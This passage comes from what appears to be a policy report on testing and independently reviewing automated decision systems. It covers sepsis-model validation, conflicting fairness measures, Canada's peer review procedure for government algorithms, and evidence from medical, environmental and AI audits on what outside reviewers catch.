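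NHLBI also calls the model "63% effective", which misreads the AUROC. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not the share of cases a hospital will catch at a particular alert setting, which here was only a third.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for "predicting" sepsis in a patient whose doctor already suspected it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in official quality measures and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

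Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis from theirs. He seems right about Epic's calculations, but a hospital buys such a model to find the patients its doctors would otherwise miss, and Epic's definition left those patients out. Only 12 per cent of the alerts in the Michigan test were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

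### Test data unlike the place of use

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, alongside the original model. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. The new version did better at every site, but its results still varied considerably between them. In the table, the alert threshold is the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases included in the test.

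| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. A bigger test at Emory wouldn't have revealed this. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better where more patients already have sepsis when they arrive, because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. They advise each hospital to test the model locally, and the same advice applies to a welfare office that buys software tested in another city.

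The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour and had no blood count. If those patients were counted as missed, the share of sepsis patients the model caught at Michigan would drop from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

The labels have improved but are still imperfect. The new study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered certain tests and antibiotics, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. The study was also not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

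Even what counts as one prediction can change the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues evaluated the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they treated every score as a separate prediction. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent. The first method suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

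By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### Fairness measures that conflict

An agency might reasonably want a fraud model to catch the same share of fraud in every group, to be right equally often when it flags someone, and to have the same wrongful-flag rate for everyone. If fraud is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model that catches any fraud can't do all of this. The following example has two groups of 1,000 people:

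| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 200 |
| Fraud caught (60%) | 60 | 120 |
| Total flags, if half are right | 120 | 240 |
| Honest people flagged | 60 of 900 | 120 of 800 |
| Wrongful-flag rate | 6.7% | 15% |

The first two measures are equal, and that forces the third apart. In general, if *b* is the share of a group that commits fraud, *s* is the share of fraud the model catches and *v* is the share of flags that are right, then:

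wrongful-flag rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

When *s* and *v* are the same for both groups, the wrongful-flag rates can match only if *b* is also the same or every flag is right. The agency could raise the threshold for Group B until the wrongful-flag rates were equal, but it would then catch a smaller share of that group's fraud. Testing more people would measure this conflict more precisely, but it would not resolve it.

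The size of the conflict also depends on the labels. If officials have investigated Group B more aggressively, its recorded fraud rate may be too high, and some of the apparent need for unequal treatment would come from those investigations.

Improving one measure may not improve another. Roy and colleagues compared two adjustments on their artificial patient data. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group's scores, so that a score of 20 per cent meant a 20 per cent risk, produced better probabilities but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 runs.

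Roy and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the organisation using the model, and suggest basing it on how each error harms people. They would prioritise the missed-case rate for sepsis alerts, because a delay of hours can be fatal. For benefit fraud, there is a strong case for the wrongful-flag rate, since an honest claimant may go without money while officials investigate. A team should choose the measure before it sees the results, so that it can't calculate several and report the most flattering one.

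### Reporting test results as risks

Fairness tests often produce a single number, such as an average gap between groups. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a decision-maker also needs to know how likely a harmful gap is and how good the evidence is. Of the 21 fairness measures for hiring software they reviewed, 20 describe how severe unfairness is and only one expresses a probability. Of 28 sets of published results, 21 included no indication of how much the figures might vary.

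To show an alternative, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2024 experiment on résumé screening. The original researchers had put names associated with Black and white men and women on otherwise equivalent résumés, then had language models rank them for real job advertisements. Wilson and colleagues looked at the top 50 candidates and divided the selection rate of the less favoured group by that of the more favoured one. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination.

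For one model, the ratio between Black and white men averaged 0.763 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.759 to 0.768), but it ranged from 0.042 to 1 in individual screenings. It fell below 0.8, the first cut-off for harm, in 55 per cent of screenings. When Wilson and colleagues applied a cut-off of 0.666, based on statistical significance, to the same data, the share of screenings counted as harmful dropped to 21 per cent. Allowing for both cut-offs and for sampling error, they put the probability of harm between 20 and 57 per cent.

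Low ratios also occur by chance, so the 55 per cent figure needs a baseline. If an employer picked 50 people at random from 100 applicants split evenly between two groups, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about 32 per cent of the time, but below 0.666 only about 3 per cent of the time. The lower cut-off is therefore better at separating bias from chance. Chance also can't explain how heavily the rankings leaned one way in the original analysis, where 85.1 per cent of tests significantly favoured white names and 8.6 per cent favoured Black names. Newer models may behave differently.

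Wilson and colleagues propose a one-page "AI Risk Report Card" that lists the activity, the possible harm, its severity, its probability, the strength of the evidence and an overall rating. They rate their own evidence as weak, partly because the experiment had no human recruiters. They haven't tested whether the card improves decisions.

The approach would still improve many assessments. Suppose a benefits agency finds that its model wrongly flagged 14 of 100 honest claimants in a small minority, compared with 10 per cent of other honest claimants. Someone shown only those rates might conclude that the minority is worse off. A fuller report would add that the minority's true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 22 per cent, and that the agency relied on officials' past decisions to establish who was honest. The official deciding whether to launch would then know that the minority might face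 no extra risk or more than double the risk, and could ask for more cases to be tested first.

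## How independent expert review is carried out

The people who test a system before launch have usually built it or want to use it. In an independent expert review, someone without that interest examines their results and might notice, for example, that a reassuring fairness test included only 60 people from a minority group. Canada's federal government has published a detailed procedure for these reviews.

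### Where Canada's procedure came from

Canada's directive required peer review from the start, but no department had done one. The government asked University of Ottawa professors Kelly Bronson, a social scientist, and Jason Millar, who works on the ethics of engineering, to design a process. *Peer Review for Automated Decision-Making Tools*, their report, came out in 2020. In the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, Millar recalls that they found nobody else in the world doing this kind of review. They studied privacy assessments, environmental assessments and research ethics boards instead, then tested their draft with civil servants from several departments.

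The trials exposed some practical problems. When a department buys a system, the vendor has to supply documents and answer the reviewer's questions. This can be expensive, so Bronson and Millar advise departments to plan for the cost when they buy. They also found that departments assigned responsibility for reviews ad hoc, which is a problem because civil servants often change jobs. Their report names someone responsible for each step and recommends a team of AI ethics experts to serve the whole government.

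The Government of Canada released its own guide, which draws heavily on the report, in January 2025, almost five years after departments were first required to get reviews. The 2021 version of the government's directive required departments to consult an expert but did not require them to publish anything. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2022) proposed that departments finish the review and publish it before launch, and the 2023 version of the directive included both requirements.

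### Choosing the reviewers

Peer review is required for systems at Level II and above. If several experts review a Level II or III system, one of them combines their contributions into a single report. Level IV requires at least two experts and two independent reports, so anyone who reads both can see where the experts disagree.

The Government of Canada wants reviewers to cover technical subjects, such as statistics or machine learning, and ethical ones, such as privacy or public policy. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts, and must be able to get the necessary security clearance. One person will rarely be qualified to judge both a model's error rates and its effects on disabled claimants. The government strongly recommends using several reviewers at every level, but a department needs only one to comply at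 Levels II and III.

Under the Government of Canada's 2023 directive, reviewers can come from government, universities, non-governmental organisations or private firms. A department can also ask the Treasury Board Secretariat for an advisory board to do the review. Government experts who review a Level IV system must come from one of four federal bodies, such as Statistics Canada or the National Research Council.

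Reviewers have to disclose conflicts of interest, which can include earlier work on the system, ties to the department and payment for the review. The department decides whether it can manage the conflict. If it can't, it should not hire the reviewer, and it should end any agreement it has already signed. The guide also advises departments to:

- choose experts from outside the department;
- pay the reviewer's institution, where possible, instead of the reviewer;
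- be wary of arrangements in which two departments review each other's systems.

These rules deal with existing ties but do less about the hope of future work, which gives a consultant a reason to go easy on a department that might hire them again. Naming the reviewers in the report helps a little, because a careless review could damage their reputation.

### What the reviewer gets to see

The department has to start the one-to-three-month review early enough to fix whatever the reviewer finds, but late enough for the reviewer to see something close to the finished system. Privacy assessments should come first, and the security assessment should at least be under way. The final report should state which version of the model the reviewer examined, since a later version may behave differently.

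The department supplies the completed questionnaire and the evidence behind it, including the origin of the data, the model's performance, bias test results, the source code, and where a human can intervene. It is also supposed to volunteer known weaknesses, such as incomplete training data. The 2023 directive called for experts to review only the system, but a draft amendment added the impact assessment and supporting documents. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), this change was meant to match the guide.

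Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible". If the department removes identifying details from the data, it should work out with the reviewer whether the remaining data is enough for a proper review. This matters most for checking fairness, because reviewers can't compare groups by age or ethnicity if those details have been removed to protect claimants' privacy.

Vendors' software is harder to review. The 2023 directive requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary systems when an audit, investigation or court case makes it necessary, and to let outsiders review them. Its list of these occasions doesn't name peer review, so a careful department would write the reviewer's access into the purchase contract.

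The department also has a lot of control over how the review describes the project. It writes the agreement, including the review's objective, and the Government of Canada's *Peer review statement of work template* suggests "an informed technical and ethical assessment" for that objective. Under the government's *Peer Review Report Template*, the department also writes the report's background section, which explains whom the system affects and how much it influences a decision. A reviewer should check that section as carefully as the rest. If the department describes a fraud score as only helping officials to prioritise their work, readers may not realise that a high score can delay a payment someone needs for rent.

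### Checking the risk level first

The reviewer starts with the answers that produced the system's impact level. Under the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, the reviewer checks whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. The reviewer also checks whether a different level would change the review. For instance, a Level III system that turns out to be Level IV needs a second expert and a second report.

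Correcting a single mitigation point can change a system's impact level. For example, a system with a raw score of 95 and 62 mitigation points has just enough points to drop from Level III to Level II. If the department claimed one of those points for an audit trail and the reviewer finds that the system doesn't keep one, the total falls to 61 and the system returns to Level III. A human must then make every final decision, and under the 2024 draft the deputy head must approve the launch instead of an assistant deputy minister. A reviewer who began with the model's accuracy before checking the score could spend weeks checking the system against the wrong requirements.

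Reviewers can correct factual answers most easily. They can establish whether a system uses personal data, but they will find it harder to disprove the department's opinion that wrongly refusing a claim would have only a "moderate" impact. They could ask for evidence, such as how long appeals take and how many claimants have savings to live on while they wait.

The reviewer can't change the level directly, because only the department can redo the questionnaire. The guide doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement between them. This is a significant gap because the department may save a lot of money by staying at the lower level.

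### The checklist and the report

Once the level is settled, the reviewer works through the rest of the checklist, which has 49 main questions under ten headings, including data quality, fairness, privacy, security and readiness for use. Fairness has the most questions, with nine. They include whether the data represents the people the system will serve, whether the department has measured performance for different groups, and whether clients will get a meaningful explanation of a decision.

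Reviewers can answer many of the questions by checking that something exists, such as a privacy assessment or a plan for eventually retiring the system. Others require judgment, such as "Is evidence of bias testing sufficient?" The checklist sets no minimum sample size or maximum gap between groups, so the answer depends on the reviewer. A statistician would probably reject a test of 100 people per group because it could easily miss one group being wrongly flagged twice as often as another, while a reviewer with a background in public policy might accept it.

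One checklist question is whether the department has "adequately considered" whether the system's benefits exceed its potential harms. A reviewer could answer yes and still think the department reached the wrong conclusion. Reviewers may comment on matters outside the checklist, and it would be useful for them to say whether they agree with the department's conclusion.

The final report confirms the impact level, classifies problems as major or minor, and recommends specific actions. Major issues cast doubt on the project's validity or quality and often require substantial changes before launch. Minor issues, such as a suggestion to add another performance measure, don't undermine the project's overall quality.

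The department then responds in writing, either committing to changes or explaining why it rejects a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme considers the report and the response before the launch. At Levels III and IV, someone more senior gives final approval, but the guide doesn't mention sending them the report.

Departments must publish the review before launch, in English and French. They can publish a plain-language summary instead if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure, but they should justify the choice. They write the summary in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages departments to publish their responses too, but does not require it.

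### Reviewing without repeating the tests

Reviewers assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so they don't have to run the model, recalculate its error rates or collect new cases. This keeps the work affordable and limits how many people handle sensitive data, but a reviewer can approve a wrong number if the method behind it sounds reasonable. For example, a reviewer who had read only the Toronto kidney model's original results could easily have missed the file-format problem that made the model fail in the hospital.

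Some checks take less work than repeating everything. With a table of predictions, outcomes and group membership, a reviewer could recalculate the wrongful-flag rates in an afternoon, without seeing the source code or anybody's name. Reading a few dozen randomly chosen case files would help the reviewer judge whether the recorded outcomes were right. The guide allows this kind of work, so a department that wanted a tougher review could write it into the agreement.

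### A review of a work permit model

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises a review carried out before the guide came out. International Experience Canada lets young people from partner countries work in Canada. The department built a system to pick out routine applications and automatically mark the applicants as eligible. Officers still check whether anything, such as a criminal record, bars those applicants from entering the country, and they make the final decision. The system follows fixed rules that officers already used, and involves no machine learning.

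The reviewers were data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. They worked from documents provided by the immigration department, including the impact assessment, an analysis of effects on different groups, the proposed plan for quality checks, and descriptions of the system's rules. They concluded that the model was "highly accurate and interpretable" and that they had no significant concerns about its use. The summary of their review includes no accuracy figure or finding on whether the impact level was right, although validating the impact assessment was one of the review's goals.

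The reviewers made two recommendations:

- The department should explain its quality checks more clearly, including who would audit the model after launch and respond to concerns.
- It should explain how it would train officers not to rely too heavily on the model. An officer who knows that the model found an applicant eligible might be less strict in the remaining checks.

The second recommendation shows that an outsider can contribute without running anything. The model could apply its rules perfectly and still change how officers judge a different question.

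In response, the immigration department updated its quality strategy to define roles. Twice a week, staff would fully assess a random sample of applications by hand. A data team would produce weekly statistics, which could become less frequent after three months if the results were good. The department didn't publish the sample size, which determines how much the checks can detect. If staff checked 25 files each time, they would have examined 650 after 13 weeks. Even if they found no errors in those files, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.5 per cent, by the rule of three.

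The department's answer on training is less convincing. The department mostly described existing training, and said that the model's rules were left out of the user manual to reduce over-reliance. But the reviewers were worried about officers who know the model's result, and leaving out the rules doesn't hide the result. Officers who don't know the rules may also find it harder to notice when one doesn't suit an unusual applicant. The directive in force at the time required training that would enable employees to "review, explain and oversee" a system.

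The clearest change was therefore to the plan for monitoring the model. The summary doesn't mention any change to the model itself, which is unsurprising because the model was simple and the reviewers liked it. The public had no real chance to comment before the model launched on 7 November 2023, because the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* gives that same day as the release date of the project's record. The directive requires publication before launch but sets no minimum interval between the two.

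Other federal bodies reviewed some of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's other systems. Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, wrote the review published with the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitor records. The National Research Council reviewed a system for sorting overseas visa applications in 2018, before the directive existed. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for that system, the department acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the directive. Federal reviewers can easily get security clearance and understand how government works, but they are less independent than an academic or an advocacy group because they serve the same government.

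### How other fields arrange review

#### EU notified bodies

In the EU, a notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products before they go on sale. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, most Annex III systems never go to one. The provider checks its own compliance for all the listed uses in areas such as benefits, hiring, education and policing, so a system like DWP's would get no outside review before launch. Biometric systems are the exception, but even their providers can often avoid a notified body by following the EU's technical standards in full. High-risk systems in products such as medical devices go through the checks that already apply to those products. A notified body has more power than a Canadian reviewer. It can examine the training and test data, run its own tests and refuse the certificate the provider needs. But the provider chooses and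 pays the body, which gives the body some reason to be accommodating.

#### Model validation in banks

Banks have long used models to set loan terms and estimate losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge" by people with the skill to find a model's flaws, no stake in the outcome, and enough influence to get changes made. These reviewers could be bank employees if they were sufficiently independent of the model's developers and users. They examined the model's logic, compared its predictions with actual results, and kept checking it after launch. US regulators began revising the guidance in 2025, so the 2011 text may not reflect banks' current duties. An internal team can get to know a model far better than an outside academic who has only three months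 and a set of documents. However, the guidance was mainly meant to protect banks from bad decisions, and a model can be profitable while treating some borrowers unfairly.

#### Research ethics boards

In the US, a research ethics board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The federal rules require at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest can't vote on the study. The board can demand changes or reject the study, and the institution's managers can't overrule a rejection. The board has much more power than a Canadian peer reviewer, whose recommendations the department can decline. But under the rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A board could approve a study that trains a fraud-detection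 model on volunteers' data without considering how the model would later affect claimants.

#### Police data ethics committees

West Midlands Police, one of the largest forces in England, has had a standing committee on data ethics since 2019. The force's analysts bring it proposals for predictive models and other data projects, and its independent members advise the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner. A standing committee can see a project several times as it develops and remember what the force promised earlier, whereas a reviewer hired for one project usually leaves after writing the report. The committee publishes papers and minutes, so outsiders can follow its objections. The chief constable can go ahead with a project without the committee's support.

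#### Comparing the designs

No arrangement here combines a reviewer chosen by an outsider, the power to stop a launch and a published report. Canada could get closer without much expense. The Treasury Board Secretariat could keep a list of qualified reviewers, assign one to each project and charge the department a standard fee. Reviewers would have less reason to please the department. The government could also bar a department from launching a system until it resolves every major issue or gets a minister's written permission to proceed.

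| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Access | Power to stop a launch | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's peer review | The department | The department, if there is a fee | Documents, and the model where possible | None | Full report or plain-language summary |
| EU notified body | The provider, from the approved bodies | The provider | Documents, data and its own tests; sometimes the model's internal parameters | Yes, by refusing a certificate | Details of the certificate, but not the full assessment |
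| US bank validation (2011 guidance) | The bank | The bank | The model, its data and its results, with less for vendors' models | Only if the bank grants it | None, though bank supervisors can read the findings |
| US research ethics board | The research institution | The institution or the study's sponsor | Study plan and consent documents | Yes | Usually none |
| West Midlands police committee | The commissioner and the force | The commissioner and the force | Papers and presentations from the force's analysts | None | Papers and minutes |

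## Whether independent review finds what insiders miss

Independent review costs money and can hold up a launch for months, so it is only worth requiring if outsiders find problems that the builders missed or kept quiet about. People who favour it usually rely on some mix of these claims, each of which evidence could support or refute:

- Builders want to launch, so they describe weak results kindly. If that is true, people with no stake in the system should report worse results for it.
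- Builders share blind spots. If so, an outsider should notice different faults, not just confirm the ones the builders already know about.
- Builders lack some of the expertise they need. If so, a reviewer from another field should raise problems that a second engineer would not.

External reviewers have weaknesses too. They depend on what the builder shows them, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that internal auditors may know a system in more detail. External reviewers are also often paid by the organisation they review. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by independence. Self-review is the lowest grade, and the highest requires an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited organisation. It places most third-party audits of algorithms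 below the top grade because the audited organisation pays for them. Good reviewers are also scarce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite a survey in which only 37 per cent of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

A little probability shows why shared blind spots matter so much. Suppose the builder misses a fault with probability *a*, the reviewer misses it with probability *b*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is:

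ab + ρ√[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

If an internal team and an independent reviewer each miss 20 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. That rises to 12 per cent if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 per cent if the correlation is 1, in which case the reviewer adds nothing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* applies this reasoning to AI tools that audit other AI systems. An auditing tool built on the same underlying model as the system it checks may fail on the same cases, even if a separate company runs it.

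### How many errors reviewers catch

The closest experiments on what reviewers catch come from medical publishing. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Smith (1997), the journal's editor at the time, reported in an editorial, *Peer review*, that nobody spotted more than five weaknesses and 16 per cent spotted none.

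The trial, published in 1998, also randomised whether reviewers knew who had written the paper and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither made a noticeable difference, with group averages between 1.7 and 2.1. This is some reason to doubt that naming reviewers makes them much more thorough, though publishing their names, as Canada does, might work better than having them sign a report to a journal.

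Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it helped very little. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, estimates that training helps each reviewer find about half an extra error, though this is based on one trial and has low certainty.

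These counts may understate what reviewers noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, someone who had unknowingly reviewed a doctored *BMJ* paper recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted. A reviewer who has already found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. But this can't fully explain the low counts, because Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40 per cent of them mentioned the biased randomisation, a basic flaw in a clinical trial.

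Whether more reviewers would solve the problem depends on whether they overlook the same things. The table starts from the 29 per cent of major errors that an average reviewer found in the first paper. One column assumes that every error is equally hard to spot. The other assumes that two errors are easy (each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one) and seven are hard (11 per cent).

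| Number of reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found if two are easy and seven are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 38% |
| 5 | 82% | 57% |

The more pessimistic column is probably more realistic, since some flaws are much better known than others. A department that can afford two reviewers should therefore pick people who find different things difficult, such as a statistician and someone who has handled benefit appeals.

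Reviewers of AI systems ought to do better than these medical reviewers did, because a journal reviewer typically spends a few unpaid hours on a manuscript, while Canada's procedure allows months and can include the source code. But a reviewer could in principle have found every planted error by reading the paper, and a fault like the Toronto kidney model's can't be found by reading alone.

The trials also had no group of insiders, so they measure how much outsiders catch but not whether outsiders catch more than the builder's own colleagues would. A government could test this by planting errors in a copy of an old AI assessment and giving it to both outside experts and staff from another team. The errors could include a fairness test on only 60 people or a miscalculated rate of wrongful flags. If both groups found the same errors, the cost of outside review would be hard to justify.

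### What happens when the auditor's pay changes

A reviewer can also see a problem and leave it out of the report. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many audits cost less than a proper set of measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the readings.

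The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half continued under the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They had an independent technical agency repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
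- In the second year, they told auditors that their pay would depend on how accurate their readings were.

To find out how often auditors misreported under the old system, the researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so they showed compliance without looking suspiciously low. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance.

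Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully about the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Average pollution at the plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

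Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central pay without repeat measurements might have done little, because an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still skipped the work. The threat of a repeat was quite strong. Each reading had an independent 20 per cent chance of being repeated, so if an auditor invented ten, there was an 89 per cent chance that the agency would repeat at least one of them.

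The 29 per cent figure is no guide to how many AI reviews are dishonest. The audit firms in Gujarat competed on price for repeat business, which gave them a stronger temptation to be dishonest than a professor has when reviewing one government system. Emissions are also easier to check. Competent technicians should get similar readings from the same chimney, but an AI reviewer often has to judge questions on which competent experts may reasonably disagree, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh its harms.

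The parts of an AI review that involve counting are more like the Gujarat audits. A second team could draw a new sample of cases and recalculate the wrongful-flag rate, and a government could require this for a random fifth of all reviews. More accurate reports might not lead to safer systems, though. The Gujarat regulator imposed its harshest penalties on plants far over the limit, so those plants had good reason to respond when the audits became more reliable. An AI deployer that faces no consequences for a bad review has less reason to change anything.

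### An audit of a child-welfare model

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an AI audit in which outsiders found a great deal. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas, their auditing organisation, examined a national model already in use in a Latin American country, which scores children so that local offices can decide whom to help first. The international institution that had funded the model pushed for the audit, and the ministry responsible for family policy received it. The auditors got broad access to the data, which covered 3.9 million children and 280 variables from seven administrative sources.

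The model was supposed to identify children whose rights were at risk, but it predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Its developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without ever entering such a programme, for example because it has no places left or nobody reports their case. The scores therefore directed caseworkers towards children who resembled past cases and away from those the state had never noticed.

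The headline AUROC of 0.94 was misleading too. At the threshold used for alerts, the system caught 73 per cent of the children who were later separated, so a caseworker who trusted the 0.94 might have relied too much on a low score. Only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated. If the model flagged the top 5 per cent of all 3.9 million children, it would flag 195,000, of whom only about 8,500, or one in 23, would later be separated. That ratio gives a much better idea of what a flag means than the AUROC does, though some of the other flagged children would still need help.

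The auditors also found that:

- the developers had left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information when they trained and tested the model, but the system scored those children every month anyway;
- children from indigenous communities got higher risk predictions than others even though the model did not use indigenous status;
- children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, possibly because many migrant children lack the identity number that links their records;
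- the model used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers.

It is less clear how much of this the insiders had missed. The developers presumably knew why they had picked the target, and they knew they had removed older teenagers from the training data. An outsider may have been most useful for telling the people who used the scores what the developers already knew. The gaps between groups are more likely to have been new to insiders, because Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that in several of their engagements nobody had run the relevant analysis.

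Their account is limited as evidence because they are describing their own organisation's work, and confidentiality prevents them from naming the country, so nobody else can check it. Before the audit, Eticas had also warned publicly that the model would end up detecting poverty. The findings may still be right, and the mismatch between target and purpose would be a serious flaw whoever pointed it out.

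Nobody outside knows whether the ministry fixed anything. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

### What a police ethics committee changed

The data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police has left a longer record. For *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues interviewed 26 people involved with the committee and read its papers. Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chairs the committee. Other members of the research team did the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*, but her role is still a reason for some caution about the findings.

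The clearest success involved a project to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers told the committee that the predictions were 54 per cent accurate. The committee kept replying that this "ain't good enough", as one interviewee from the police side put it, and the project was shelved partly for that reason. The code turned out to contain an error, and the true accuracy was much lower. The committee had not found the error, but it needed only independence, not technical skill, to reject a figure that was poor even as the developers reported it.

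In another case, the committee worried about bias in a model that estimates which offenders will move on to more harmful crimes. The force removed records of stops and searches in which officers had found nothing. One police interviewee said the model worked as well without those records. The committee also asked whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity, so the force's analysts checked and concluded that it couldn't. The analysts say they now warn colleagues to consider how the committee will react before proposing something, an effect that counting recommendations would miss.

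The committee was less good at following technical details. A later evaluation by the force's analysts found that only 38 per cent of the offender model's positive predictions were right, well down from the original tests. The wrongful-flag rate was about 7 per cent. The analysts presented their evaluation in November 2022, and the minutes record no comment from the committee on the fall. Insiders had found and reported a problem that the committee apparently missed, although the minutes aren't a full transcript and someone may have raised it.

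Lack of time also made review difficult. West Midlands PCC (2023), the office of the local police and crime commissioner, describes a meeting where members discussed a model for assessing stalkers. They doubted the assumption that a specialist clinic would reliably notice when the model was wrong, and they didn't understand how a parallel model of harm to victims would work. They ran out of time and had to ask for another meeting.

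The committee also depended on the force's records. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator reprimanded the force over data protection failures. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024) records that analytical tools may therefore have assessed people using data partly about someone else. The problem affected projects the committee had already reviewed. Discussing a model's design would not have revealed it, but comparing a sample of records with the original case files might have.

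One police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which they did not need because the committee only advises. Delay is a fair objection, but here it came partly from confusion about the committee's authority. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) found that UK police projects often reach ethics committees after forces have spent a lot of time and money on them, which makes it harder for a force to accept a fundamental objection.

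### Reviewing a project before it gets its money

Stanford University tried to avoid that problem by reviewing AI research before it begins. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme. Applicants for certain grants must write a statement on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. The grant programme withholds the money until the review is finished.

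Early statements gave some support to the claim that builders play down risks. Researchers would name a possible harm and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers changed the instructions to require a plan for dealing with the harm.

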